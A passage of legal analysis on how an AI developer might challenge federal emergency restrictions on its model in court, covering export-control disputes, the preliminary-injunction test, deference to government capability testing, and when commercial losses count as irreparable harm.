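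The D.C. Circuit applied this standard to the export Act in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labour. The company sought a preliminary injunction but lost because it could not show that the department had clearly violated the Act. The arguments about remote access would probably fail for the same reason. The Harvard essay concludes that the legal basis for the Fable directive is "novel and uncertain", and that uncertainty helps the government because the challenger must show a plain violation.

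A procedural claim might do better. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. If the Act requires that process, skipping it looks more like the error in *Leedom* than a disputed reading of "export" does. The government would reply that the Act also lets the Secretary impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence.

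Constitutional claims also survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee could not sue under the APA, but the Supreme Court let his constitutional claims continue because Congress had not clearly barred them. Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims either. But a developer cannot simply relabel a statutory argument as a constitutional one, because the Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.

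Due process is the most promising constitutional claim for a company that has not seen the evidence against it. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. An AI developer that won on this ground might get the test results and a chance to answer them while its model stayed offline.

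A developer could also make two First Amendment arguments. The first would adapt Legion's argument that the model and its answers are informational materials. Congress protects such materials in the government's emergency sanctions law but not in the export Act, so a developer would have to recast the argument as a constitutional claim about speech. The second is retaliation, which Anthropic alleged when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks of a technical fix, which suggests that his concern about the safeguards was real.

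If any of these claims looks strong enough, the judge can still issue an ordinary preliminary injunction, because that power does not come from the APA. The export Act also excludes section 702, which contains the APA's general consent to suits against the government, so the developer should name Lutnick as a defendant as well as the United States. Under *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), a court can restrain an individual official who acts beyond his legal powers or violates the Constitution, even without that consent.

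The department's regulations also allow the developer to appeal to the undersecretary, who can suspend the decision while the appeal is pending. An appeal in June would have been awkward because Kessler was the undersecretary and his superior had signed the letter.

### Whether a court could have ruled in time

Under the Washington district court's local rules, the government has seven days to answer a motion for a preliminary injunction. If Legion had filed one with its complaint on June 23, the answer would have been due on June 30, the day Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic could have filed sooner, but even if it had done so on June 15 and asked for an urgent hearing, the judge could have held the hearing as late as July 6 under the rules.

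Judges can go faster than the rules require. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic sued in March over its dispute with the Pentagon and won an injunction on March 26, which the judge delayed for seven days so the government could appeal. A temporary restraining order could have come within days, but to get one in June, Anthropic would have had to show over a single weekend that Lutnick had plainly exceeded his powers, without having seen his evidence. An 18-day restriction can therefore easily end before a judge decides a contested motion for a preliminary injunction, although a developer that can show the government very clearly broke the law might still get a restraining order in time.

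These odds give a developer good reason to negotiate, and they strengthen the government's position in the negotiations. Anthropic probably got its models back sooner than it would have by suing, but it accepted a stricter filter and made promises that no court had said the government could demand. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models.

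Lifting the controls would not necessarily have ended Legion's case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List and said it would not put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because the government had failed to show that it would not repeat its conduct. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick similarly reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Legion could have cited that letter to argue that its suit should continue, but after June 30 a judge would have had no restriction to suspend.

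## The four-factor test and the chance of winning a technical dispute

Where the APA applies, the developer still has to show that it deserves temporary relief while the case is pending. Federal judges consider the strength of its case, the harm it will suffer while it waits, the harm an order would do to others, and the public interest. The strength of the case may be the hardest factor for an AI developer, because it has only days to persuade a judge that government testers probably misjudged a model few outsiders have studied.

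### The two versions of the test

The four questions come from *Virginia Petroleum Jobbers Association v. Federal Power Commission* (1958). The commission had refused to let a group of fuel dealers join its proceedings on a gas company's application. The dealers asked the D.C. Circuit to halt the proceedings while they appealed, and the court refused. The Supreme Court later adopted nearly the same list for stays, and Chief Justice Roberts applied it in *Nken*.

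Preliminary injunctions went much longer without a fixed list of factors. The Supreme Court first set out a four-factor test for them in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). In three earlier environmental cases it had relied on general principles, according to *A Mild Winter* (2013). In *Winter*, environmental groups argued that the Navy should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before training with sonar off southern California, because the sound could injure whales and dolphins. A trial judge ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It thought the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the groups' interests.

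| Factor | Stay under *Nken* | Preliminary injunction under *Winter* |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The movant makes a strong showing that it is likely to succeed | The movant is likely to succeed |
| Harm to the movant | Whether the movant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay | The movant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction |
| Harm to others | Whether a stay will substantially injure other parties | The balance of equities tips in the movant's favour |
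| Public interest | Where the public interest lies | An injunction is in the public interest |

Trial judges generally apply the *Winter* test to a section 705 postponement. Gorton (2026), in *Venezuelan Association of Massachusetts v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services*, called the standards for a postponement and a preliminary injunction identical, and Judge Kennelly took the same view in the district court ruling on migrants from Myanmar. The developer's March 2 request would therefore have to meet the *Winter* test. If the developer won on March 10, the government would have to meet the *Nken* test to suspend that ruling.

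The developer would have to show that it is likely to win its lawsuit, but the government would then need to show only that it is likely to win its appeal. As Judge Julius Richardson explained in a separate opinion in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026), a plaintiff must satisfy every *Winter* factor, so the government wins its appeal if the plaintiff has failed on any of them. The Secretary could therefore get the 90-day order reinstated without defending the tests, for instance by persuading the appeals court that the developer's losses were not irreparable.

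In *Nken*, the U.S. Supreme Court called likelihood of success and irreparable harm the most critical factors. A judge considers harm to others and the public interest only after the movant has shown both. A stay is meant to give judges time to decide a case properly without the delay causing permanent damage, so a judge has little reason to interrupt a government decision if the movant can safely wait or will probably lose anyway. The Court also held that neither a "better than negligible" chance of success nor a mere possibility of irreparable harm is enough. It did not name a percentage in either *Nken* or *Winter*.

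The harm-to-others and public-interest factors merge when the government is the opposing party, because the harm the Secretary would claim from a stay is harm to the public the order protects. A judge who weighed that harm under both factors would count it twice.

The merged factors can favor either side. Roberts warned judges not to assume that delaying one deportation does the public no harm, and noted that the interest in prompt removal may be greater when the person is particularly dangerous. The Secretary could make the same argument about a particularly dangerous model. But in the Massachusetts case, Gorton reasoned that the public generally has no interest in continuing an unlawful policy. He found that staying one part of an immigration policy served the public because the challengers had shown that part was very likely unlawful.

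Under Gorton's reasoning, a strong case helps the movant on two factors, likelihood of success and the public interest. That reasoning is less convincing for a capability determination, because the Secretary might skip a step that Congress required and still be right that the model is dangerous. A stay would then correct the legal error but expose the public to the danger.

### Whether severe harm can make up for a weaker case

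Suppose the judge thinks the developer has a 40 percent chance of winning but would suffer enormous and permanent losses from the 90-day order. Whether the developer can get relief may depend on where it sued.

The D.C. Circuit relaxed its 1958 test in *Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission v. Holiday Tours* (1977). A tour-bus company faced closure while it appealed an order against it. The court let it keep operating because the company had raised a serious legal question and the other three factors strongly favoured it. Lawyers call this approach a sliding scale because a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another.

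Lawyers and judges disagree about whether the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale survived *Winter*. *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, reported that the Court had rejected it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent, which Brown and Fazio quote, that the Court had never rejected the sliding scale.

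Part of the disagreement exists because a sliding scale can work in two directions. The lower courts in *Winter* had let a strong legal case make up for uncertain harm, and the Supreme Court held that harm must be likely however strong the case is. The AI developer wants severe harm to make up for an uncertain case. The words "likely to succeed" in the *Winter* test count against that argument, but the Court did not need to decide the point because it did not rule on the strength of the groups' claims.

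The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has kept this second kind of sliding scale. Like the AI case, *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011) concerned an official emergency, which the Forest Service had declared so that companies could start logging a burned forest in Montana before opponents could bring an administrative appeal. The Ninth Circuit reversed a judge who had refused to stop the logging. It held that "serious questions" about the merits are enough if the balance of hardships tips sharply towards the challenger. The challenger must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction serves the public interest.

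A developer based in San Francisco would gain from suing at home, though perhaps less than it hoped. The Secretary will argue that the hardships tip sharply in the government's favor because the model threatens the public. If the judge takes that threat seriously, the developer will still have to show that it will probably win.

Other courts are stricter. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, also accepts serious questions about the merits in private disputes, but generally not when someone challenges government action taken in the public interest under a statute. The Fourth Circuit requires the movant to satisfy each factor separately. Justice Anthony Kennedy took a similar view of stays in his *Nken* concurrence, writing that a strong showing of likely success or of irreparable harm does not excuse the movant from showing the other.

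The D.C. Circuit, which would probably hear many AI cases, has not settled whether likelihood of success is a separate requirement. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), where two scientists challenged federal funding of research on embryonic stem cells, the court read *Winter* as at least suggesting that it is. The court did not decide the question because the scientists would have lost under the sliding scale as well, and it has left the question open in later cases. A developer suing in Washington should assume that it needs to show that it will probably win.

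The sliding scale appeals to judges who cannot yet tell which side is right and want to avoid the worse mistake. It works less well in AI cases because almost any serious restriction on a leading model will cost the developer a lot of money. If large losses and a respectable legal argument were enough, courts might suspend most emergency orders, including many they would later uphold.

### Deference to scientific predictions

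The developer's chance of winning differs from the chance that the Secretary is wrong about the model, because under the APA a judge asks whether the agency considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion. A judge might think the testers are probably wrong and still expect the government to win.

Judges defer most when an agency makes predictions in a field where the science is unsettled. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactive material. Nobody could test that assumption over the thousands of years involved. The Supreme Court upheld it and said that a court reviewing scientific predictions within an agency's expertise must generally be "at its most deferential".

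The Court took a similar approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit had faulted federal officials for not studying the effects of more drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, telling judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an environmental review. The government would argue that choosing research tasks for an AI model calls for the same sort of judgment.

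A developer has two good replies. First, testers can run a model again the same week, whereas the commission could not watch nuclear waste for thousands of years. Second, whether the model finished a research project without human help looks like a fact that someone can check in the logs. The government has a stronger case when it defends its judgments about how much help should count, which projects resemble real research, and what a given score implies about danger.

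The other reply is that a new testing office may lack the expertise of the commission, which had regulated nuclear power for years. The office may have examined only a handful of models, and the developer's engineers probably know the model better than anyone in government, although they also have an interest in the outcome. A judge could reasonably give more weight to the office's prediction if the office had published its methods and shown that its earlier predictions came true.

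Under *Loper Bright*, the judge does not defer to the agency on what the statute means. If Congress allowed emergency orders only for "imminent" danger, the developer could argue that a danger several generations of models away does not qualify. That argument is safer than attacking the tests because it does not require the judge to choose between two groups of engineers.

Judges also defer to official predictions when they consider harm. In *Winter*, the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the lower courts for giving too little weight to senior naval officers, who had described specifically how the restrictions would weaken sonar training. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed the officers' concerns as speculative, but Roberts wrote that concerns about the effects of an injunction are nearly always speculative. The Secretary would rely on that passage, but a statement that a model might cause some unspecified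 disaster would deserve less weight than the officers' detailed account of their own training programme.

### Attacking the explanation

A developer may do better by challenging the Secretary's explanation than by challenging the science. The leading example is *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), about ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The agency had set emission limits for power plants and factories in 23 states, based partly on which controls would reduce pollution most cheaply across the group. Lower courts then blocked the plan in about half of those states. The challengers argued that the agency had never explained why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states.

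The Supreme Court stayed the plan by five votes to four after the D.C. Circuit had refused to. Justice Gorsuch wrote that each side had strong arguments about harm, so the result depended on who was likely to win the case. He thought the challengers were likely to win because the agency had not given a reasoned answer to a concern raised in public comments. The majority did not find that the limits were scientifically wrong.

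Justice Barrett, dissenting for four justices, thought the Court had blocked a major rule on a weak and undeveloped theory. She doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough with the agency, and she thought the record suggested that the limits did not depend on how many states took part. She also criticized the majority for acting in a highly technical case without fully engaging with a very large record.

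In the AI case, suppose the developer's engineers had told the government's testers in February that a person chose the research question in every run the model passed, but the Secretary wrote in the order that the model works "without human help" and didn't address the objection. A judge could see the omission by reading the objection and the order. An order with as little explanation as Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would be even easier to challenge if the APA applied to it.

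An emergency order usually has no comment period, however, so the Secretary may have received few objections and can say there was no time to answer them. A developer should send its objections in writing as soon as it learns the test results. *Ohio* is also a poor guide to how quickly a court would rule, since the Supreme Court took about eight months to rule on the challengers' application.

A win on this ground may not last either. Judge Kennelly pointed out in the Myanmar case that the plaintiffs were asking only for a new decision made by lawful procedures, which could reach the same result. If the Secretary needed a week to write a better explanation, the developer might gain only a week's use of its model.

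### What a judge can check in a few days

The Supreme Court acknowledged in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that judges usually decide preliminary injunctions on less complete evidence than at trial. In the AI case, the judge might have the Secretary's order, a test report and a few sworn statements from each side.

In a few days, a judge can find out whether the testers used the version of the model named in the order, whether the scores match the report, and whether the logs show that a person intervened. The judge is unlikely to settle in that time whether success on short exercises means that a model could run a research programme lasting months. Specialists may disagree about that even with all the data.

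The government can't easily repair a weak test after the developer sues. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If the testers run a better experiment on March 5, the government's lawyers can't use it to justify an order issued on March 1. They could still cite the result as evidence that a stay would be dangerous, and the Secretary could issue a new order based on it.

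*Stays of Injunctive Relief* (2019) argues that judges deciding whether to stay an injunction during an appeal should not predict who will win, because they have too little time to assess the merits and tend to make their final decision match their early prediction. It would have them consider instead the harms, the public interest, and whether events could prevent the appeals court from giving meaningful relief. The warning about early predictions is sound, particularly for technical evidence. But in an AI case this approach would favour whichever side described the worse harm, so a Secretary with weak evidence of a grave danger could win without anyone assessing that evidence.

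Secrecy makes the judge's task harder. The testing process under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and other capability tests may be too. Courts sometimes read classified evidence without showing it to the challenger, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) when it upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' licences on security grounds. If a court did this in a dispute about testing, the judge would not hear from the people most likely to find a mistake. An engineer from the company might notice within minutes that a test prompt gave away part of the answer, while a judge reading alone probably would not.

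If the government's evidence is classified, a judge could ask for an unclassified summary, let lawyers with security clearances see the evidence, or press the government to make its case from public material. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

Evidence may also turn out to be false after an appeal has begun. In the Social Security case, the government admitted after the appeal hearing that it had given the trial judge inaccurate information about access to personal data. The Fourth Circuit called the admissions alarming but reviewed the injunction on the evidence the trial judge had seen, and left the corrections for that judge to consider later. An AI developer that found a serious error in the government's test data during its appeal would probably also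 have to go back to the trial judge.

### Four good chances can make a poor one

A developer with a good argument on every point can still have a poor chance overall. Suppose it must persuade the court that Congress allowed review of emergency orders, that the order is final enough to challenge, that the court may consider the company's own test results, and that those results show the finding was unreasonable. If it has a 70 percent chance on each issue, and the result on one does not change the odds on another, its chance of winning all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

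Judge Richardson used this reasoning in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of Teachers v. Scott Bessent* (2025). Unions and individuals had won an injunction to keep staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) out of personal records at three agencies. Richardson wrote that the plaintiffs faced a "multiplicative problem" because they had to win several separate issues while the government needed to win only one. In his example, a 75 percent chance of winning each of five issues also gives about a 24 percent chance of winning them all. The court vacated the injunction.

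The decision's mathematics was binding law for less than eight months before the full Fourth Circuit rejected it in the Social Security case in April 2026. Nine of the fifteen judges joined that part of the ruling. Judge Toby Heytens doubted that judges could usefully distinguish a 70 percent chance from a 75 percent one, especially on a new legal question. He also objected that the earlier decision had not defined independence or explained what to do when success on one issue affects the odds on another. He wrote that a plaintiff must still be likely to succeed but does not face an additional hurdle just because its case has many parts.

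Richardson replied for six judges that a case gets harder to win as the number of issues a party must win grows, even if the issues are related. He denied that judges must always assign numbers. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that lawyers estimate their chances every day when they decide whether to take a case or settle it.

Richardson's arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on how the issues are connected. Suppose a judge who accepts the AI developer's first argument is much more likely to accept the rest, so that each win raises the developer's chance on the next issue to 90 percent. The developer's overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 51 percent, more than double the original figure. It can't exceed 70 percent, because the developer still has to win the first issue.

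The calculation also changes when the developer has several independent arguments that the order is unlawful and needs only one to succeed. If it has three, each with a 40 percent chance of success, it would win on at least one about 78 percent of the time. In the Massachusetts case, Gorton examined each claim separately. He rejected the challenge to a one-year limit on certain work permits but stayed the penalties for not paying an annual asylum fee, because the agency had probably adopted those penalties without a required public comment period.

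The Fourth Circuit's rejection of the multiplication rule binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, so government lawyers can still argue for the rule in California or Washington. A developer can reduce the risk by leading with a claim that depends on few other issues, such as that the Secretary ignored a written objection, rather than a claim that the whole testing method was unsound.

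## When a developer's commercial loss counts as irreparable

Even a developer that will probably win its lawsuit can't get a postponement on March 10 unless it will probably suffer irreparable harm while it waits. It will lose something, since its researchers can't use their best model, but judges have long held that lost money is ordinarily not enough, because a court can usually award money later.

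### The rule on economic loss

Lawyers usually start with *Wisconsin Gas Company v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985). Federal regulators had removed contract terms that made customers pay for gas they never took. Three pipeline companies asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the change. The companies predicted that their customers would buy less, that they would find no other buyers, and that they would owe their own suppliers for gas they could not sell.

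The judges denied the requests and called them an abuse of the judicial process. None of the companies had evidence that any supplier meant to stop dealing with it, and one admitted that a customer was taking more gas than its contract required. Even if the prediction came true, the companies could recover the money in several ways.

The judges said that the harm must be "both certain and great", and so imminent that the movant needs relief now. But they went on to ask whether the harm was likely, which is also the standard in *Winter*, so "certain" overstates what they required. The movant must prove the harm with evidence and show that the challenged action would directly cause it. A financial loss that the company could recover later counts only when it threatens the company's existence.

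U.S. Supreme Court justices disagree about how much evidence a movant needs. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting from a stay the Court granted in 2022, wrote that evidence of irreversible injury must clear "a high bar".

The developer can easily show that its harm is imminent, because the Secretary's order took effect on March 1. A developer challenging a rule with a later start date might fail on this point alone. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend federal limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, partly because the challengers had not shown irreparable injury (Legal Planet, 2024). The Supreme Court also refused in October, in a case called *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* that is separate from the ozone dispute of the same name. Kavanaugh (2024) thought the challengers had a strong legal argument, but they did not need to start compliance work until June 2025, and he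 expected the appeals court to rule before then.

### Money the government will never repay

The developer's best answer to *Wisconsin Gas* is that nobody will repay what it loses while the order is in force, even if a court later finds the order unlawful. Sovereign immunity bars suits for money against the federal government unless Congress has consented to them, and the APA allows only claims for "relief other than money damages".

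A Fifth Amendment claim for compensation for a taking of the developer's property is a poor substitute for a stay or injunction, though the government might propose it. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. A takings claim also normally requires that officials had legal authority to act, which the developer denies.

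In a separate opinion in *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that obeying a regulation later held invalid "almost always produces the irreparable harm of nonrecoverable compliance costs". The case concerned whether a mining company could bypass the usual review process, not when a court should grant a stay, but some appeals courts have adopted a similar view. According to 600 Camp's *Injunction Appetite* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in a 2023 dispute over a minimum-wage rule that such costs are typically irreparable and that the challengers did not need to give a precise dollar figure.

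The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) also helps the developer. Public health officials had banned many evictions during the pandemic, and the Court let a ruling against the ban take effect. It found that landlords were at risk of irreparable harm because they were losing rent with "no guarantee of eventual recovery". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the harm was smaller because tenants still had to pay as much as they could.

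A leading AI developer can't claim the modest means that the Court attributed to many landlords, but its losses are harder to recover than theirs because it has nobody to pursue for them. A landlord could still pursue a tenant for unpaid rent.

If any unrecoverable cost counted as irreparable harm, the requirement would disappear from most suits against federal agencies, because almost every regulation costs somebody money and the government almost never pays damages. Samuel Bray, a law professor, makes this criticism in a post reprinted as Libertarian Guide's *Three Thoughts on the Stay Denial in West Virginia v. EPA*. He says that routine compliance costs traditionally did not count, though ruinous ones could, and that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have abandoned that distinction. Bray (2025) argues in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* that judges should use preliminary injunctions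 to protect their ability to give a useful remedy at the end of the case.

Cass (2019) takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks courts should give more weight to the harm from leaving legally doubtful rules in force, because regulations often heavily burden particular companies and a stay is sometimes the only way to get meaningful review.

Trial judges in Washington have found a workable middle position. In *Air Transport Association v. Export-Import Bank* (2012), a judge observed that if every unrecoverable loss counted as irreparable, a loss of one dollar would qualify. He required the loss to have a significant effect on the company. Under that approach, the developer doesn't have to face bankruptcy, but a large dollar amount isn't enough by itself. A loss of $100 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but it could force a small developer to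 close.

The Supreme Court has not settled on a standard for when commercial loss is irreparable. When it suspended a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in 2022, it cited billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs, and Brooks (2023) complains that it almost ignored the harm on the other side. Kavanaugh's 2024 statement about the power plants went back to treating irreparable harm as a serious requirement. Vladeck, in *Bonus 103*, agrees with the statement but finds it hard to reconcile with opinions that Kavanaugh and Gorsuch had written or joined earlier that year.

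### The evidence in Xiaomi's case

The closest precedent for an AI developer may be *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), in which a smartphone maker challenged a national security label. On January 14, 2021, the Defense Department listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares from March 15. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the restrictions three days before they were due to start.

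Xiaomi showed the judge losses that had already happened. Its share price had fallen 9.5 percent, reducing its market value by about $10 billion, while the shares of similar companies rose. A large European customer had cancelled a planned partnership, and two others said they would have to focus on different brands. Two senior recruits had turned down jobs because of the label, and the company's senior director of corporate finance had resigned over it. A third of the money Xiaomi raised in 2020 had come from American markets, so it would need to replace about $1.5 billion.

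The government called the harms Xiaomi claimed theoretical and said they did not threaten the company's existence. Judge Contreras replied that a company has to show a threat to its existence only when it could recover the money later. Since sovereign immunity barred recovery, serious losses were enough, and he thought Xiaomi's plainly qualified. He also found irreparable harm to Xiaomi's reputation. He cited an older case in which the government had tried to make a producer label its ham "imitation ham", and reasoned that if that label could damage a company's good name, a link to weapons of mass destruction could too.

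In May the parties in *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021) submitted an agreed proposed order, and the judge then removed the designation.

Xiaomi's win owed a lot to the weakness of the government's case. The Defense Department had relied on an award to Xiaomi's chief executive and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and its lawyers could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese government. A Secretary with a serious test report would be much harder to beat. But the ruling shows what evidence a developer should collect in the first week after a finding, such as emails from departing customers, letters from lenders and recruits' reasons for declining jobs.

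### Survival, customers and reputation

A developer's safest argument is that the loss threatens its survival, which counts as irreparable harm even if the company could recover the money later. Courts in the European Union also look for this threat before they treat financial loss as irreparable. A large developer with several other models on sale would struggle to show it. A start-up whose only product is the restricted model might succeed if it could produce its bank balance, its monthly costs and a letter from an investor making the next payment conditional on access to the model.

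A developer can more easily prove that it has lost customers if the Secretary bans sales. It can count cancelled subscriptions and estimate the revenue from contracts it was about to sign. Customers who rebuild their software around a rival's model may not return after 90 days, so the developer can lose market share as well as 90 days' revenue. But the order in the invented case restricts only internal use. If the developer has not yet released the model, it has no customers for that model, and it would need evidence that the order is driving away buyers of its other products.

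A developer may have trouble showing that a finding about its model's capabilities harmed its reputation. No developer wants the government to call it a military threat, but a finding that its model can do AI research without human help could impress investors and attract customers. The developer would have a stronger claim of reputational harm if the Secretary had also called it careless, or if customers said they feared that the government would restrict its other models next.

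A stay may not repair much reputational damage, because the written finding remains. The developer should therefore explain how a stay would help, perhaps with a customer's statement that it will sign a contract once the restriction is lifted.

### Lost time in a technical race

The developer's main loss from a ban on internal use is delay. Its engineers go back to an older model, experiments take longer, and the next model arrives later.

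In *In re NTE Connecticut*, the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar loss from a missed commercial opportunity as irreparable. A company planning a gas-fired power plant needed to enter an auction for the right to sell electricity capacity in New England, but federal regulators cancelled its eligibility. They argued that economic loss is not irreparable. The court granted a stay on February 4, three days before the auction, with one judge dissenting. Writing for the court, Rao (2022) explained that without the stay the company would have lost rights worth millions of dollars that it could not recover after the auction.

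A developer might face a deadline like that if a customer were choosing a supplier in April, or if a shared computing cluster were available only in May. Usually it won't have such a deadline. It can also cite *Mova Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Shalala* (1998), in which the D.C. Circuit took seriously a generic-drug maker's loss of its head start over later competitors. But Congress had given that company a 180-day head start, and no law entitles an AI developer to stay ahead of its rivals.

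The developer can at least estimate the delay. Suppose the model lets the developer's staff do research 1.5 times as fast. The work they do without it during the 90-day order would have taken 60 days with it, so the order sets them back 30 days. If the model tripled their speed, the delay would be 60 days. In general, the delay is 90 × (1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is the speed-up, so it never exceeds 90 days if the speed-up stays constant. The delay could be longer if the model would have produced a successor that sped up research further.

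Estimating what those days are worth in dollars is much harder. A 30-day delay might cost almost nothing if rivals are a year behind, or a great deal if one of them releases a similar model two weeks earlier. Judges often treat a loss as irreparable because nobody can measure it in money, as Contreras did with Xiaomi's reputation. But a developer that can't measure its loss may also struggle to show that the loss is large. Records of how many experiments the model ran each week, and of how the release schedule slipped after March 1, would be more persuasive than a chief executive's statement that the company is in a race.

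The evidence of delay can also damage the developer's case against the finding. The developer says the model can't do research without human help, and it must also argue that losing the model would seriously harm its business. Both claims can be true, because a tool can save engineers a lot of time without being able to work alone. But the larger the speed-up the developer claims, the more plausible the Secretary's finding looks. A developer that swore to a tenfold speed-up would have a hard time persuading the judge that the testers had exaggerated.

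The claim also depends on whether the developer's competitors are restricted too. If the Secretary suspends only one company's model, its rivals gain 90 days. If he suspends every model above the same test score, the developer loses time but may lose little of its lead over other American companies.

Delay is nevertheless the harm that best fits Bray's narrower view of preliminary injunctions. The developer's main complaint is lost time, which a later judgment can't restore, not the cost of obeying a rule.

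### Trade secrets and constitutional rights

The Secretary might also require the developer to hand over its training methods, or plan to publish a test report that reveals them. Disclosure to rivals is an easy case of irreparable harm because the secrecy can't be restored. Disclosure to a few government testers is less serious if they must keep the material confidential. To show irreparable harm in that case, the developer would need evidence that the testers' security was poor.

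A developer trying to keep a government report from revealing its trade secrets should argue that publication would be unlawful, for example under the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal employees to reveal such information without legal authority. Harm alone may not be enough. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court recognized that disclosure destroys the value of a trade secret but refused to block disclosure that Congress had authorized, because the company could seek compensation for a taking. A judge who accepts the developer's argument could suspend publication of the report without letting the developer use the model.

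Constitutional claims can make irreparable harm easier to show. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is irreparable. The developer could use that rule if the Secretary stopped it from publishing research or punished it for criticizing him. It would have more trouble arguing that running a model inside the company is protected speech.

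Judges disagree about whether a violation of other constitutional rights is irreparable harm in itself. In the D.C. Circuit's *John Doe Co. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2017), a company under investigation argued that the bureau's structure was unconstitutional. The court denied the company an injunction pending appeal. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented and would have found irreparable harm "almost by definition". Xiaomi also claimed harm from a denial of due process, but Contreras did not decide that point because he found enough harm on other grounds. A developer that has never seen the test results should make the due process claim and also bring evidence of its lost research time.

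### When the developer's own conduct weakens its claim

*Wisconsin Gas* requires that the harm result directly from the government's action, which lets officials argue that a developer caused its own losses. For example, when Anthropic responded to the export directive by turning off Fable 5 for Americans too, the government could have called the loss of those customers a business choice. Anthropic would have had a good reply, since it had no quick way to check its users' nationality. That reply would have been weaker after several weeks, when Anthropic might have built a way to check.

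Waiting to sue can also weaken a developer's claim of irreparable harm. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), a trademark dispute, a federal appeals court thought a delay of more than ten weeks undercut the bank's claim of urgency. The developer in the invented case sued after one day, so delay should not hurt its claim. A developer that first spends two weeks negotiating can explain that it was trying to avoid a lawsuit, and should keep a dated record of its proposals. Xiaomi took 15 days to sue and another 19 to ask for an injunction, and still won, though the restrictions had not yet taken effect.

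A late request can also leave too little time for relief to seem worthwhile. In June 2021 Kavanaugh voted to leave the eviction ban in place partly because it was due to expire in a few weeks. Officials reimposed it three days after it expired, and in August the Court ruled for the landlords. An AI developer that gets its hearing in mid-May could cite that history to argue that the Secretary may renew the order.

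Suppose the developer had voluntarily stopped using the model for two weeks in January to improve its security. The government will say that a company that chose to pause once can tolerate another pause. The developer can answer that it picked the dates, kept the model available for urgent repairs, and could have restarted at any time. Two weeks is also much shorter than 90 days. If judges treated every pause as proof that a ban does no harm, companies would have a reason not to pause when they found a problem.

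The government has a much better argument if the pause was still in effect on March 1, because the order then causes the developer no loss until the day it would have resumed work. A company that had planned to restart on April 15 could claim harm for at most the last 45 days, and it would need documents showing that the plan was real.

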